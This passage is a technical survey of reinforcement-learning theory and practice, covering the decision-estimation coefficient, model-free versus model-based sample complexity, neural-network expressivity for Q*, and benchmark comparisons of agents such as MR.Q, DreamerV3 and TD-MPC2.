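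*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) gives the two results in the table for the setting where the class contains the optimal policy and the learner can start from μ but not return to visited states. Li obtained them with the help of GPT 5.6 Pro. The algorithm for strong coverage splits the episode into blocks and works backwards over them, as PSDP does over steps. It learns each block at once by importance sampling, which increases the number of samples by a factor of A^L for a block of L steps. An error can grow by a factor of the coverage ratio at each boundary between blocks, and the number of samples grows with the square of this error growth.

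With 100 steps, two actions and a ratio of 8, one block of 100 steps gives a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. A hundred blocks of one step give 2 × 8¹⁹⁸, or about 10¹⁷⁹. Four blocks of 25 steps give 2²⁵ × 8⁶, or about nine trillion. This is still too large to be practical, but Li proves that for a fixed number of actions and a fixed ratio, no learner can avoid exponential growth in √H.

The polynomial result in the last row is for block MDPs, where each image reveals one of a few hidden states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm builds a policy emulator, a small table of states and transitions in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the real environment. The algorithm doesn't need a list of candidate decoders. The emulator is a learned model, but it doesn't have to describe the images or any behaviour that doesn't affect the values of the policies in Π.

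Suppose an expert shows the learner Q* for every action in each state it visits. If Π contains the optimal policy, the number of samples the learner needs no longer depends on the spanning capacity C_span. Otherwise, Jia and colleagues show that this number can still be at least proportional to C_span, even if some policy in Π earns as much as the optimal one from the starting state.

### Policy-gradient methods

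Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its reward. If they have no other information about the environment, the lower bounds for policy classes apply to them too. Earlier work showed that their gradients can vanish when exploration is hard. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result with a generator implies that a better way of using the policy class would not solve the problem in general.

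In the tree with one good leaf, the gradient can nearly vanish at a policy that is far from optimal. Suppose a policy has one parameter for each of 20 steps, the log-odds of choosing the correct one of two actions, and starts by choosing both with equal probability. Its average reward is 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth of the best possible, and the derivative with respect to each parameter is 2⁻²¹. The length of the whole gradient is about 0.000002, so it is almost zero, as it would be near an optimum.

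Guarantees for these methods therefore add assumptions and often promise something weaker. According to *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026), the basic method REINFORCE needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples under standard regularity conditions on the policy, and a variance-reduced method, DEF-PG, needs 1/ε³. Such rates normally count the samples needed until the gradient's norm is at most ε, but in the tree it is already that small at the start. The paper's matching lower bounds apply to a learner that sees rewards and the gradients of its log-probabilities but not the states or actions, so they don't directly limit methods that use whole episodes.

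A small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only under further conditions. Conservative Policy Iteration, a 2002 method by Kakade and Langford that improves a policy in small steps, requires a good starting distribution μ and a policy-complete class. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that it can fail if the class contains the optimal policy but is not policy-complete. Some versions of policy gradient explore on their own, but their guarantees rely on stronger assumptions about the transitions or the functions that the learner fits.

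## The cost of estimating a whole model: the decision-estimation coefficient

Low Bellman rank and small coverability each make learning possible, but the secret-path family shows that neither is necessary. In supervised learning, a single number, the VC dimension, determines whether a class of classifiers can be learned. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* proposes the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) as a counterpart for learners that choose their own data. The DEC gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret for any class of environments. The bounds differ mainly by a factor of log|M|, which comes from estimating a whole model, and much of the later work tries to reduce this factor.

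### A game between regret and information

In each round the learner picks a policy π and observes one episode. As in the offline version of this game, J_M(π) is the expected reward of π in environment M and π_M is the best policy there. Write M(π) for the probability distribution of the episode. Suppose the learner currently believes in a reference model M̄. It chooses a probability distribution over policies, and then an opponent chooses any M in the model class. The learner pays

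E[J_M(π_M) − J_M(π)] − γ · E[D²(M(π), M̄(π))]

where the expectation is over the learner's choice of π. The DEC, written dec_γ, is the value of this game when both sides play as well as possible and the reference is the worst one for the learner.

The first term is the learner's regret. The second contains the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, where P and Q are an outcome's probabilities under the two models. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they don't overlap. The opponent looks for an environment where the learner's policies do badly but the episodes look much as the reference model predicts. γ sets how much regret each unit of this distance offsets.

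Take a bandit with A actions. In the reference, every action pays 1 with probability 1/2. In alternative i, action i pays with probability 1/2 + Δ. The squared Hellinger distance is about Δ² if the learner tries action i and 0 otherwise. The learner does best to choose uniformly, so its regret is Δ(1 − 1/A), its information is Δ²/A, and the game is worth

Δ(1 − 1/A) − γΔ²/A

The opponent's best choice is Δ = (A − 1)/(2γ), which gives (A − 1)²/(4Aγ), or roughly A/(4γ). For 10 actions and γ = 1,000, the value is about 0.002. If the learner saw the rewards of all the actions in every round, its information would be Δ² whatever it played, and the value would fall to about 0.0002. In both problems the coefficient shrinks like 1/γ, and the factor in front grows with the number of separate things the learner has to try.

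The distance compares whole distributions because rewards can carry useful information that their average leaves out. Suppose the low-order digits of the best action's reward encode that action's number. The average reward hardly changes, but trying the action once identifies it as the best. With A actions and T rounds, regret falls from about √(AT) to about A, and the DEC reflects this improvement. For a thousand actions and a million rounds, regret falls from about 32,000 to about 1,000.

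### From estimates to decisions

The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm (E2D) plays this game in every round:

1. Estimate the model from all the episodes so far.
2. Solve the game with this estimate as the reference.
3. Draw a policy from the resulting distribution, play it for one episode and add the episode to the data.

The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. In round t, let D²ₜ be the expected squared distance between the true model and the estimate. The regret of the round equals (regret − γD²ₜ) + γD²ₜ. The part in brackets is at most dec_γ, because the true model is one of the opponent's options. Summing over T rounds gives

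regret ≤ T · dec_γ + γ · Est

where Est is the sum of the D²ₜ.

The factor log|M| enters through Est. A standard estimator weights each model in proportion to the probability it assigned to the past observations, and predicts with the weighted average. The true model starts with weight 1/|M|, so the average assigns the whole sequence of observations at least 1/|M| times the probability that the true model assigns it. The log-probability under the true model therefore exceeds the log-probability under the average by at most log|M|, and the expected difference is an upper bound on Est.

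For the bandit, the bound is T·A/γ + γ·log|M|, up to constants. The best γ gives 2√(AT·log|M|), which is about 7,400 with 10 actions, 100,000 rounds and a million models.

### Why the lower bound has no log|M|

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* also proves that every learner has regret of at least order

max over γ of min(T · dec_γ, γ)

on some model in the class, up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient here counts only alternatives whose best reward is not much higher than the reference's. In the bandit this gives √(AT), or 1,000 for the numbers above.

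The proof runs the learner in the reference model M̄ and records the average distribution of the policies it plays. By the definition of the DEC, the class contains an alternative M in which these policies have regret of at least dec_γ plus γ times the information they yield for distinguishing M from M̄. If they yield little information, the learner can't tell the models apart, so it plays the same policies in M and incurs this regret. If they yield a lot, the γ term makes the regret large.

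This argument compares two models at a time. Telling two models apart never costs log|M|, although finding the true one among many may.

The original upper and lower bounds also differed in which alternatives and which reference models they allowed. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removed both differences with a constrained version of the game, which drops the penalty and limits the opponent to models whose expected squared distance from the reference is at most ε². Up to logarithmic factors in T, the best possible regret is then at least T times the coefficient at ε = √(1/T) and at most T times the coefficient at ε = √(log|M|/T). In the bandit, the constraint allows Δ = ε√A, so the two bounds are √(AT) and √(AT·log|M|).

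Neither the upper nor the lower bound is always tight. A refinement of the upper bound replaces log|M| with the logarithm of the number of candidate best decisions. For a bandit with A actions, the refined bound is √(AT·log A), but the correct rate is the lower bound, √(AT). For a linear bandit, where the average reward is a linear function of d numbers describing the action, the correct rate is the upper bound, d√T, and the lower bound, √(dT), is too small. No single correction can fix both cases, so an exact answer needs some further measure of the problem.

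In reinforcement learning, estimating the model can take far more data. In the offline lower-bound family, for example, log|M| grew with the number of states, while four value functions were enough. A learner that only needs to find Q* should not need the extra data.

### Estimating only the value function

A Bellman error can replace the Hellinger distance. For a value function f, let D(f‖M) be the sum over steps of f's squared average Bellman error on the episodes that policy π generates in M. This measure depends on the learner's estimate only through its value function, so the learner can estimate f without estimating the rest of the model.

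Using the new measure in the old game doesn't work, however. Take an environment with two states, good and bad, and a secret sequence of H binary actions. Each correct action keeps the learner in the good state, and a wrong one moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The reward is 1 if the episode ends in the good state and 0 otherwise. Let the reference be f = 0, which predicts no reward anywhere. This f has no Bellman error until the learner completes the whole sequence, even though the learner can see exactly which action moved it to the bad state. Against a random secret, the regret is 1 − 2⁻ᴴ and the information is 2⁻ᴴ, whatever the learner plays. With H = 20 and γ = 1,000, the value of the game is about 0.999, so the regret bound is vacuous.

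Foster and colleagues (in the 2022 paper on model-free learning) solve this with optimism. Their version of the game replaces the best reward in M with V_f, the reward that the estimate f predicts:

E[V_f − J_M(π)] − γ · E[D(f‖M)]

In the example V_f is 0, so the learner loses nothing. More generally, the learner can play the greedy policy of f. By the identity behind OLIVE, f overestimates that policy's value by the sum of f's H average Bellman errors, e₁ + … + e_H, and the penalty is γ times the sum of their squares. Since e − γe² is at most 1/(4γ), the value of the game is at most H/(4γ), or 0.005 here.

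The estimator now has to predict high enough values, because the learner's regret in a round is

[V_f − J(π) − γD] + γ[D + (J(π*) − V_f)/γ]

where J is the reward in the true environment and π* its best policy. The first bracket is the game and the second is the estimation error, which grows if V_f is too low. The estimator therefore draws f at random from F, favouring functions with small Bellman errors on past data and giving a small bonus to functions that predict high rewards. The resulting bound contains log|F| instead of log|M|. Because f is random, its errors have to show up on data from the policies of other functions, and in a bilinear class of dimension d this raises the value of the game to about Hd/γ.

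Drawing f and playing its policy is enough in bilinear classes, but not in general. Foster and colleagues construct environments with S states and three actions where this rule has regret of at least order min(S, 2^Ω(H)), while solving the game gives regret of about √(T·log S).

### Why optimism doesn't help with Hellinger distance

Up to constants and a term of order 1/γ, the optimistic coefficient equals the ordinary one with the two arguments of the error measure swapped and the estimate drawn at random. With Hellinger distance, swapping the arguments changes nothing because the distance is symmetric, and random estimates don't help because it obeys an approximate triangle inequality. An optimistic learner that uses Hellinger distance therefore still has to estimate the distribution of whole episodes and still incurs the log|M| term.

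The Bellman error is asymmetric. D(f‖M) measures the error of the estimated value function in the real environment, while swapping the arguments gives the error of the real environment's Q* in the estimated environment. In the secret-sequence example, suppose the estimated environment gives no reward and always keeps the learner in the good state. The real Q* gives a wrong first action the value 0, but in the estimated environment that action leads to the good state, which Q* values at 1. A random first action reveals this error half of the time, whereas only one random sequence in a million reveals the error measured by D(f‖M).

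The swapped measure makes the coefficient small, but the learner can't estimate the error directly because it depends on the unknown Q* and a model of the environment. Foster and colleagues knew of no model-free algorithm that keeps this error small. Using optimism gives the same small coefficient with an error that the learner can measure on real episodes.

### Information gain without optimism

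Liu and colleagues removed optimism again in 2025. Their measure, Dig-DEC (for "dual information gain"), groups models by their Q*, and the learner keeps a probability distribution ρ over the groups. The opponent picks a distribution over models. Along with the Bellman errors, the game includes a second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ρ and the distribution over the groups that an observer who knew the opponent's choice would hold after seeing the episode. Both penalties are divided by a parameter η, which plays the role of 1/γ.

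One of the new penalty's two parts is the distance between ρ and the opponent's own distribution over groups, which stops the opponent from choosing high-reward environments that the learner considers unlikely. Because the best achievable reward is the same for every model in a group, replacing the opponent's distribution with ρ changes the average best reward by at most η plus this part of the penalty. Dig-DEC is therefore never more than η above the optimistic coefficient.

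The other part measures how much the episode reveals about the group. It uses the whole distribution of outcomes, while Bellman errors use only averages, so it can detect hidden information like the digits in the reward. Liu and colleagues give a bandit with three actions on which the optimistic algorithm has regret at least order √T and their algorithm has regret at most 1.

### Better estimates and what they are worth

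Most of the improvement in the rates comes from better estimation. To measure a squared average Bellman error, both algorithms repeat one policy for a batch of τ episodes. Foster and colleagues square the batch average. Noise makes the square too large by about 1/τ on average, and the total estimation error is of order τ + T/τ, which is √T for the best batch size. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the averages of the two halves of the batch. The product is correct on average, as in double sampling, and the total error falls to about τ + T/τ², which is T^(1/3) for the best batch size.

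If the value of the game is proportional to η, the regret is of order Tη + Est/η. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives regret of order T^(3/4) when the estimation error is √T, and T^(2/3) when it is T^(1/3). In some bilinear problems the learner has to add exploratory actions to test its hypotheses, as OLIVE does. The value of the game then shrinks only like √η, and the same two estimation errors give regret of order T^(5/6) and T^(7/9). With Bellman completeness, the learner can use squared errors without batches. Liu and colleagues reduce the estimation error in this setting from T^(1/3) to order log²|F|, which lowers the regret from T^(2/3) to √T.

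With regret of T^a, reaching an average loss of ε takes (1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) episodes. The table shows only the dependence on T and leaves out H, d and log|F|.

| Problem | Algorithm | Regret | Episodes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | optimistic DEC | T^(3/4) | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Bilinear | Dig-DEC | T^(2/3) | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Bilinear, extra exploration | optimistic DEC | T^(5/6) | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
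| Bilinear, extra exploration | Dig-DEC | T^(7/9) | 1/ε^4.5 | 32,000 | 1 billion |
| Bilinear and complete | optimistic DEC | T^(2/3) | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Bilinear and complete | Dig-DEC | √T | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |

These are large improvements within one line of research, but older optimistic algorithms had already reached T^(2/3) for both kinds of bilinear problem, and GOLF had reached √T under completeness. Dig-DEC matches these rates in two of the three cases but reaches only T^(7/9) in the third. If the goal is just to find one good policy, regardless of losses during learning, BiLin-UCB does better, with an episode count that grows like 1/ε².

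### Rewards that change between episodes

Dig-DEC offers something new when rewards can change. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a fixed layout, and before each episode an adversary sets the payment for each delivery, possibly in response to the robot's earlier actions. Regret then compares the robot with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Optimism is hard to use in this setting because the predicted value of a policy depends on rewards that the learner hasn't seen. An optimistic algorithm needs an explicit estimate of the whole reward function, and an earlier optimistic model-free method worked only if the learner saw that function in full after each episode. In the Dig-DEC game, the opponent chooses the rewards along with the transitions, so the learner doesn't have to estimate them and only needs to observe the rewards it receives.

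The groups have to change too. For a given policy, two sets of transitions now belong to the same group if the policy has the same value function under both for every possible reward function. In a linear MDP with d features, the policy then has the same average features at each step under both, so dH numbers identify a group. The learner also has to treat every policy as possibly optimal, so the logarithm of the number of groups includes the logarithm of the number of policies.

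If rewards are linear in known features, the regret is of order T^(5/6) for bilinear transitions, or T^(13/15) with extra exploration. Reducing the average regret per episode to ε = 0.1 at these rates takes about a million and 32 million episodes respectively, ignoring other factors in the bounds. Under completeness, the first rate improves to T^(3/4), which also holds for coverable environments. A learner that estimates the transition model can reach √T even when rewards aren't linear, but its bound then includes the logarithm of the number of transition models.

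If the adversary can also change the transitions in every episode, the relevant quantity is the DEC of a larger class containing all mixtures of the models. The learner then estimates only the best policy, and the estimation term in the bound is the logarithm of the number of policies. But according to Liu and colleagues, the DEC of this larger class is often so large that the bound is useless.

### What is still missing between the bounds

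For a model class whose size has a moderate logarithm, a learner can achieve regret of order T^p for some p below 1 exactly when the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The exact rate is known only up to the estimation term. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues still described the trade-off between estimation and exploration, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds, as largely unsolved.

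Less is known about value classes. The lower bound applies to the set of all environments whose optimal value function lies in F, but that set is usually so large that the matching upper bound, which contains log|M|, is useless. The bounds with log|F| use the optimistic coefficient or Dig-DEC, and Liu and colleagues leave the fundamental limits of model-free learning to future work. Their T^(2/3) rate for bilinear classes without completeness may therefore be improvable. In 2022 Foster and colleagues knew of no algorithm that achieved a √T rate for all such problems without further assumptions, and Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison lists none.

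## Neural networks: what they can represent and how the two approaches perform

The bounds so far assume that the learner's function class contains the true model or the true Q*, whichever it is learning. Neural networks of a fixed size can sometimes represent the model but not Q*, because Q* can be far more complicated. In factored environments, Q* generally loses the compactness of the transitions. Q* can also be far more complicated than the model when the state is a single number.

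### Simple dynamics with a jagged optimal policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the state s be a number between 0 and 1. There are two actions:

- Action 0 leads to the fractional part of 2s.
- Action 1 leads to the fractional part of 2s + 2⁻ᴴ and costs a small fee.

The reward is 1 if s is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The problem is discounted, with H = 1/(1 − γ). Each action's transition function is piecewise linear with at most three pieces.

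In binary, doubling s shifts every digit one place to the left and drops the first, and the reward is the first digit of s. Action 1 also adds 1 to the H-th digit of the result. With H = 4 and s = 0.011001, for example, action 0 leads to 0.11001 and action 1 to 0.11011. The added 1 becomes the first digit after H steps and earns a reward then. For H = 20, the penalty for action 1 is about 0.04, and the later reward is worth 0.36 after discounting. The best policy therefore plays action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0. This makes it alternate between the two actions over 2^(H+1) intervals of s, about two million for H = 20, and Q* is a fractal.

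Networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise, compute piecewise linear functions. A network with one input and one hidden layer of d neurons computes a function with at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward must have exponentially many pieces in H, so a network with a fixed number of layers needs exponential width. A network with about H layers could imitate repeated Bellman updates, but they found such networks hard to train even on a toy problem.

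With planning, the network can represent a simpler Q-function. Suppose the learner tries all sequences of k actions in its model and uses a Q-function only to value the state each sequence reaches. By then the important digit has moved k places forward, so a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough. For H = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces. However, the planner has to try 2ᵏ sequences, so computation grows exponentially with k.

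To see whether the effect needs a careful construction, Dong and colleagues drew environments at random, with ten steps and transition functions of at most four pieces. In 8.6% of 1,000 environments, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they sampled transitions that fluctuate more, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces. They then trained agents on one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose Q* has about 40,000. A deep Q-network with 16,384 hidden neurons did not get close to the best reward after a million episodes, and neither did SLBO or MBPO, two model-based methods that train a policy network inside a learned model. The deep Q-network did get close when it was combined with three steps of lookahead in a learned model.

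Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks' limited capacity. But by their count, a network with 16,384 neurons can have 16,385 pieces, far more than the policy needs, so training difficulties probably explain part of the result. The successful agent planned when it chose an action, while the others, including the model-based ones, had to store the whole policy or Q-function in a network.

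### Counting gates

The number of linear pieces is an awkward measure of complexity when states are not numbers. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) instead use circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs. They count a function as simple if such circuits can compute it with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates.

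In their first example, a state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. A small circuit computes the transitions. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the all-zero string can be reached from 0110 in one action but can't be reached from 0111. A circuit that computes Q* must therefore determine whether the number of 1s is even, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no small circuit of fixed depth can do this. For 20 bits, a circuit that combines AND gates with a single OR gate needs 524,288 AND gates to do it.

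The main theorems concern a broader family, in which the state contains n bits and a pointer to one of them. One action flips the bit under the pointer and the other advances the pointer. The learner earns 1 per step once the bits match a target and the pointer has reached its last position. Each wrong bit delays the rewards by one step, so computing Q* requires counting the wrong bits, which small circuits of fixed depth cannot do either. Zhu and colleagues prove the gap for every target and every order in which the pointer visits the bits. The gap also holds with high probability when a flip works only if a randomly drawn logical condition is met.

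Guhao Feng and Han Zhong, in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting is hard only for this type of circuit. A neuron adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, so a network with a few layers and polynomial width can represent Q* throughout the pointer family. In the first example, the value of a state depends only on its number of 1s, so one hidden layer of 20 neurons can compute it for 20 bits.

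Feng and Zhong therefore build environments around harder problems. In one family, a state contains a logical formula, an assignment of true or false to its variables, and a counter. At the first step, the learner can give up for a reward of 0.5 at the end. Otherwise, it sets the variables one by one and receives a reward of 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula. Small circuits of fixed depth can change a variable and check a formula. But continuing is the best first action exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so computing the best policy or Q* at that step is NP-complete.

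Another family separates policies from values. A state contains a logic circuit whose node values are unknown at first, each action computes one node, and the learner earns rewards once the output node is known to be 1. The simple rule of computing any node whose inputs are known is a good policy. Computing Q*, however, requires predicting the output before the learner has computed any nodes. Predicting the output is P-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time but probably can't be sped up much by working in parallel, as a shallow network does. Under standard conjectures, networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the model in both families but not Q*. In the formula family, they cannot represent the best policy either. The results extend to transformers.

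Feng and Zhong suggest that this helps explain why model-based learning needs fewer samples, since a simpler function fits into a smaller class and the bounds grow with the logarithm of the class size. The argument has a gap, because any model class yields a value class that is no larger. In the formula family, the rules are the same for every formula, so a designer who knows them has one candidate model and one candidate Q*, and the logarithm of each class size is 0. Evaluating Q* takes a lot of computation, but so does planning for a model-based learner, which has to solve a satisfiability problem.

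Models are not always simpler to represent than values. A circuit for Q* can always be converted into a circuit of similar complexity for the best policy, since the policy only has to compare the values of the actions. There is no such relation between the model and Q*. For example, if all rewards are zero, Q* is trivial however complicated the transitions are. Feng and Zhong regard such cases as pathological, but milder versions are common, such as when camera images contain many details that never affect the reward.

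### Do ordinary tasks look like this?

Both groups also fitted networks to data from simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Zhu and colleagues trained SAC, a standard model-free agent, on five tasks, then fitted networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to the transitions, the rewards and the agent's Q-function along its trajectories. The relative error was largest for the Q-function in every task. Feng and Zhong used four tasks, another model-free agent called TD3, several network sizes and 30,000 to 300,000 transitions. In every configuration, the error was largest for the Q-function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

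These results are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it. Nobody can compute the true Q* for these tasks, so both groups fitted the Q-function a trained agent had learned, including its mistakes. A simulated robot's state also changes little in one step, so a network that copies the current state would probably predict the next one fairly well.

Dong and colleagues looked for an ordinary task whose Q* a sufficiently large network could not represent. They tried a humanoid with changing goals, a robot hand that turns a cube and several other robot tasks, and found none. With enough samples, SAC reached the best known performance on these tasks. Lookahead made learning faster but did not improve the final result. Zhu and colleagues left open whether randomly drawn environments usually have the gap they describe.

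### Which environments deep model-free agents solve

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked which measure of difficulty predicts the success of deep model-free agents. To calculate such measures exactly, they built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. All are deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and the largest tables have tens of millions of states.

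PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the environments and a deep Q-network found one in 117, with each algorithm run for five million steps per environment.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of these environments and only 29% of the rest.

The effective horizon generalises the property. It is unrelated to 1/(1 − γ), which is sometimes also called the effective horizon. Its definition uses a learner that fixes its actions one at a time, in order. At each step, the learner tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random play, repeats this m times and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and H steps, this takes H²Aᵏm steps of experience, which equals H²Aᴱ for E = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest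 E for which the learner finds an optimal policy at least half of the time.

In the tree with one good leaf, random play almost never reaches the reward, and E is about as large as H. If the final reward instead counts the correct actions, a correct first action raises the average reward from random play by a fixed amount. A few dozen episodes are enough to detect this difference, even though the reward comes at the end, so E is small. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, E is at most 10.2. The bound is about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and the deep Q-network each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

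Laidlaw and colleagues compared five bounds with the number of steps the agents needed. The covering length is the time random play takes to try every action in every state. The planning window is how many steps of future reward a learner must consider to act well.

| Bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, deep Q-network | Typical error factor, PPO | Success predicted correctly, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
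| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

The worst-case bound is almost useless, since predicting success every time would have been right for 61% of the environments. The bound for tabular optimistic exploration, states × actions × steps, is often about the right size but is a poor guide to which environments are harder. The effective horizon ranks the environments for PPO slightly better than the deep Q-network's results do, and those results have a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's.

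It was worse at predicting how extra rewards that guide the agent would change the number of steps. In 77 modified mazes, its correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the deep Q-network, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the planning window.

The analysis covers only deterministic environments with finitely many actions and ignores generalisation between states. Computing the effective horizon also requires the complete table. None of the five bounds involves a function class, so the comparison does not test Bellman rank or coverability. The comparison does suggest that popular benchmarks contain few of the hidden action sequences that the lower bounds for exploration rely on.

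### Current agents on shared benchmarks

Most recent comparisons include two model-based designs, the Dreamer family and the TD-MPC family. Both compress an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers, and learn to predict the next latent state. *VIGOR* (2026) explains how they differ. The Dreamer family also learns to reconstruct the observation, and it trains a policy network on episodes that the model generates. The TD-MPC family does not reconstruct observations. Before every action, it searches through short action sequences in its model and uses a Q-function to estimate the value of the state where each sequence ends.

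In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) compared a new model-free agent, MR.Q, with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and several other model-free agents. MR.Q used the same settings in all 118 environments.

| Benchmark | Environments | Steps per environment | Highest average score | Position of MR.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 5 | 1 million | TD7 (model-free) | slightly behind TD7 |
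| DeepMind Control, joint positions and velocities | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q | first |
| DeepMind Control, images | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q | first |
| Atari | 57 | 2.5 million | DreamerV3 (model-based) | second |

DreamerV3 performed best on Atari, using 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. On Gym, DreamerV3 scored below TD3, a model-free agent from 2018, and it failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks in DeepMind Control. MR.Q also trains and runs substantially faster than either model-based agent.

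Later comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. *VIGOR* reports that TD-MPC2 outperforms the Dreamer family on DeepMind Control. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which extends the TD-MPC family, still treats three recent model-free agents (BRC, SimBa-v2 and DR.Q) as serious competitors, along with the model-based BOOM. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods win when interaction is scarce or expensive. That was long the usual view, but it does not fit well with MR.Q's lead on the control tasks after only 500,000 steps.

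### Why these scores do not test the theorems

MR.Q is model-free in that it never plans with a model or trains on generated episodes. But it learns to predict rewards and next latent states up to five steps ahead, and uses the resulting features as input to its Q-function and policy.

Fujimoto and colleagues motivate this with an equivalence for linear functions. Let z be the features of a state-action pair and let the value of a fixed policy be z · w. A model-based learner fits the reward as z · v and the next pair's features as zW, where W is a matrix. Adding up the predicted rewards over all future steps gives a weight vector w that satisfies

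w = v + γWw

A model-free learner instead fits z · w to the target r + γz′ · w, where z′ is the next pair's features. Least squares is linear in its target, so the fitted weights are v + γWw, and the two learners solve the same equation. Tu and Recht proved a gap between the two approaches in linear control, but their model-based learner predicts the state itself rather than the quadratic features of the value function, so their result is consistent with this one. The value error is at most the model's error divided by 1 − γ, up to constants, so features that allow accurate prediction also allow accurate value estimates.

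The agent itself departs from this theory. When Fujimoto and colleagues restored the linear value function and the original prediction targets, the average score on DeepMind Control fell by 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 with joint positions and velocities as input. Much of this "model-free" agent's strength still comes from learning a model. Removing the prediction losses lowered the score by 0.19 on the same tasks and by 0.07 when the input was images. The drop was 0.56 times TD3's score on Gym and 0.78 times the human score on Atari.

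The usual labels mostly describe what an agent does with its predictions:

| Agent | Usual label | Learns to predict dynamics | Use of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, PPO | model-free | no | none |
| MR.Q | model-free | yes | better features |
| DreamerV3 | model-based | yes | episodes for training the policy |
| TD-MPC2 | model-based | yes | search before each action |

A prediction loss also changes which lower bounds are relevant. In the secret-path family, value learning alone does not require a network to represent the coordinates that mark wrong actions, but predicting the next state does. The agent would still need an exploration incentive to try the corrected path, and Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for hard exploration.

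The most controlled comparison so far tests the effect of search. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The two agents have similar architectures, and their models were about equally accurate. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the DeepMind Control tasks tested and made MR.Q worse. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found a large performance gap between TD-MPC2 with its planner and the same trained agent using only its policy network.

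Even a perfect model does not guarantee that search helps. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the learner forward and the other nine end its chance of a reward. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences finds a useful one with probability 0.63 if it looks three steps ahead, but with probability one in ten million if it looks ten. Taking the action with the highest true value would work every time.

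They attribute the damage mainly to overestimated values. The agent trains its Q-function on the actions of its policy network but collects data with the planner. The planner searches for the action sequences with the highest predicted value, and these include actions that the Q-function overrates because it has rarely been trained on them. Taking the lowest estimate from several Q-functions counters this. With that change, their agent MRS.Q outperformed leading model-free and model-based agents across more than 50 tasks with a single set of settings. Two agents with equally good models can therefore perform very differently because of how they estimate values.

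Smaller design choices can also change scores as much as the choice of approach. Replacing MR.Q's loss for predicted rewards with a squared error raised its Gym result by 0.10 and lowered its Atari result by 0.79, in the units above. Network size also differs between agents, and a larger network may break Bellman completeness.

The scores often come from different sources. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reran DreamerV3 on Gym and DeepMind Control, with slight changes to match its own evaluation, but took the Atari scores from the DreamerV3 team. It ran the Gym experiments with the settings recommended for DeepMind Control. Its results for the deep Q-network come from a separate software framework. Such choices are normal, but they make small differences between agents hard to interpret.

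Finally, the theorems describe how the number of episodes needed in the hardest environment of a class grows with the size of the problem. Benchmarks report average scores on fixed tasks after a fixed number of steps, and no one knows whether the agents' networks can represent the true Q* or the true model of those tasks. An exponential gap would show up only in a series of increasingly long tasks with the same underlying rule. Pinon and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, and the model-free agents stopped working as the horizon grew.
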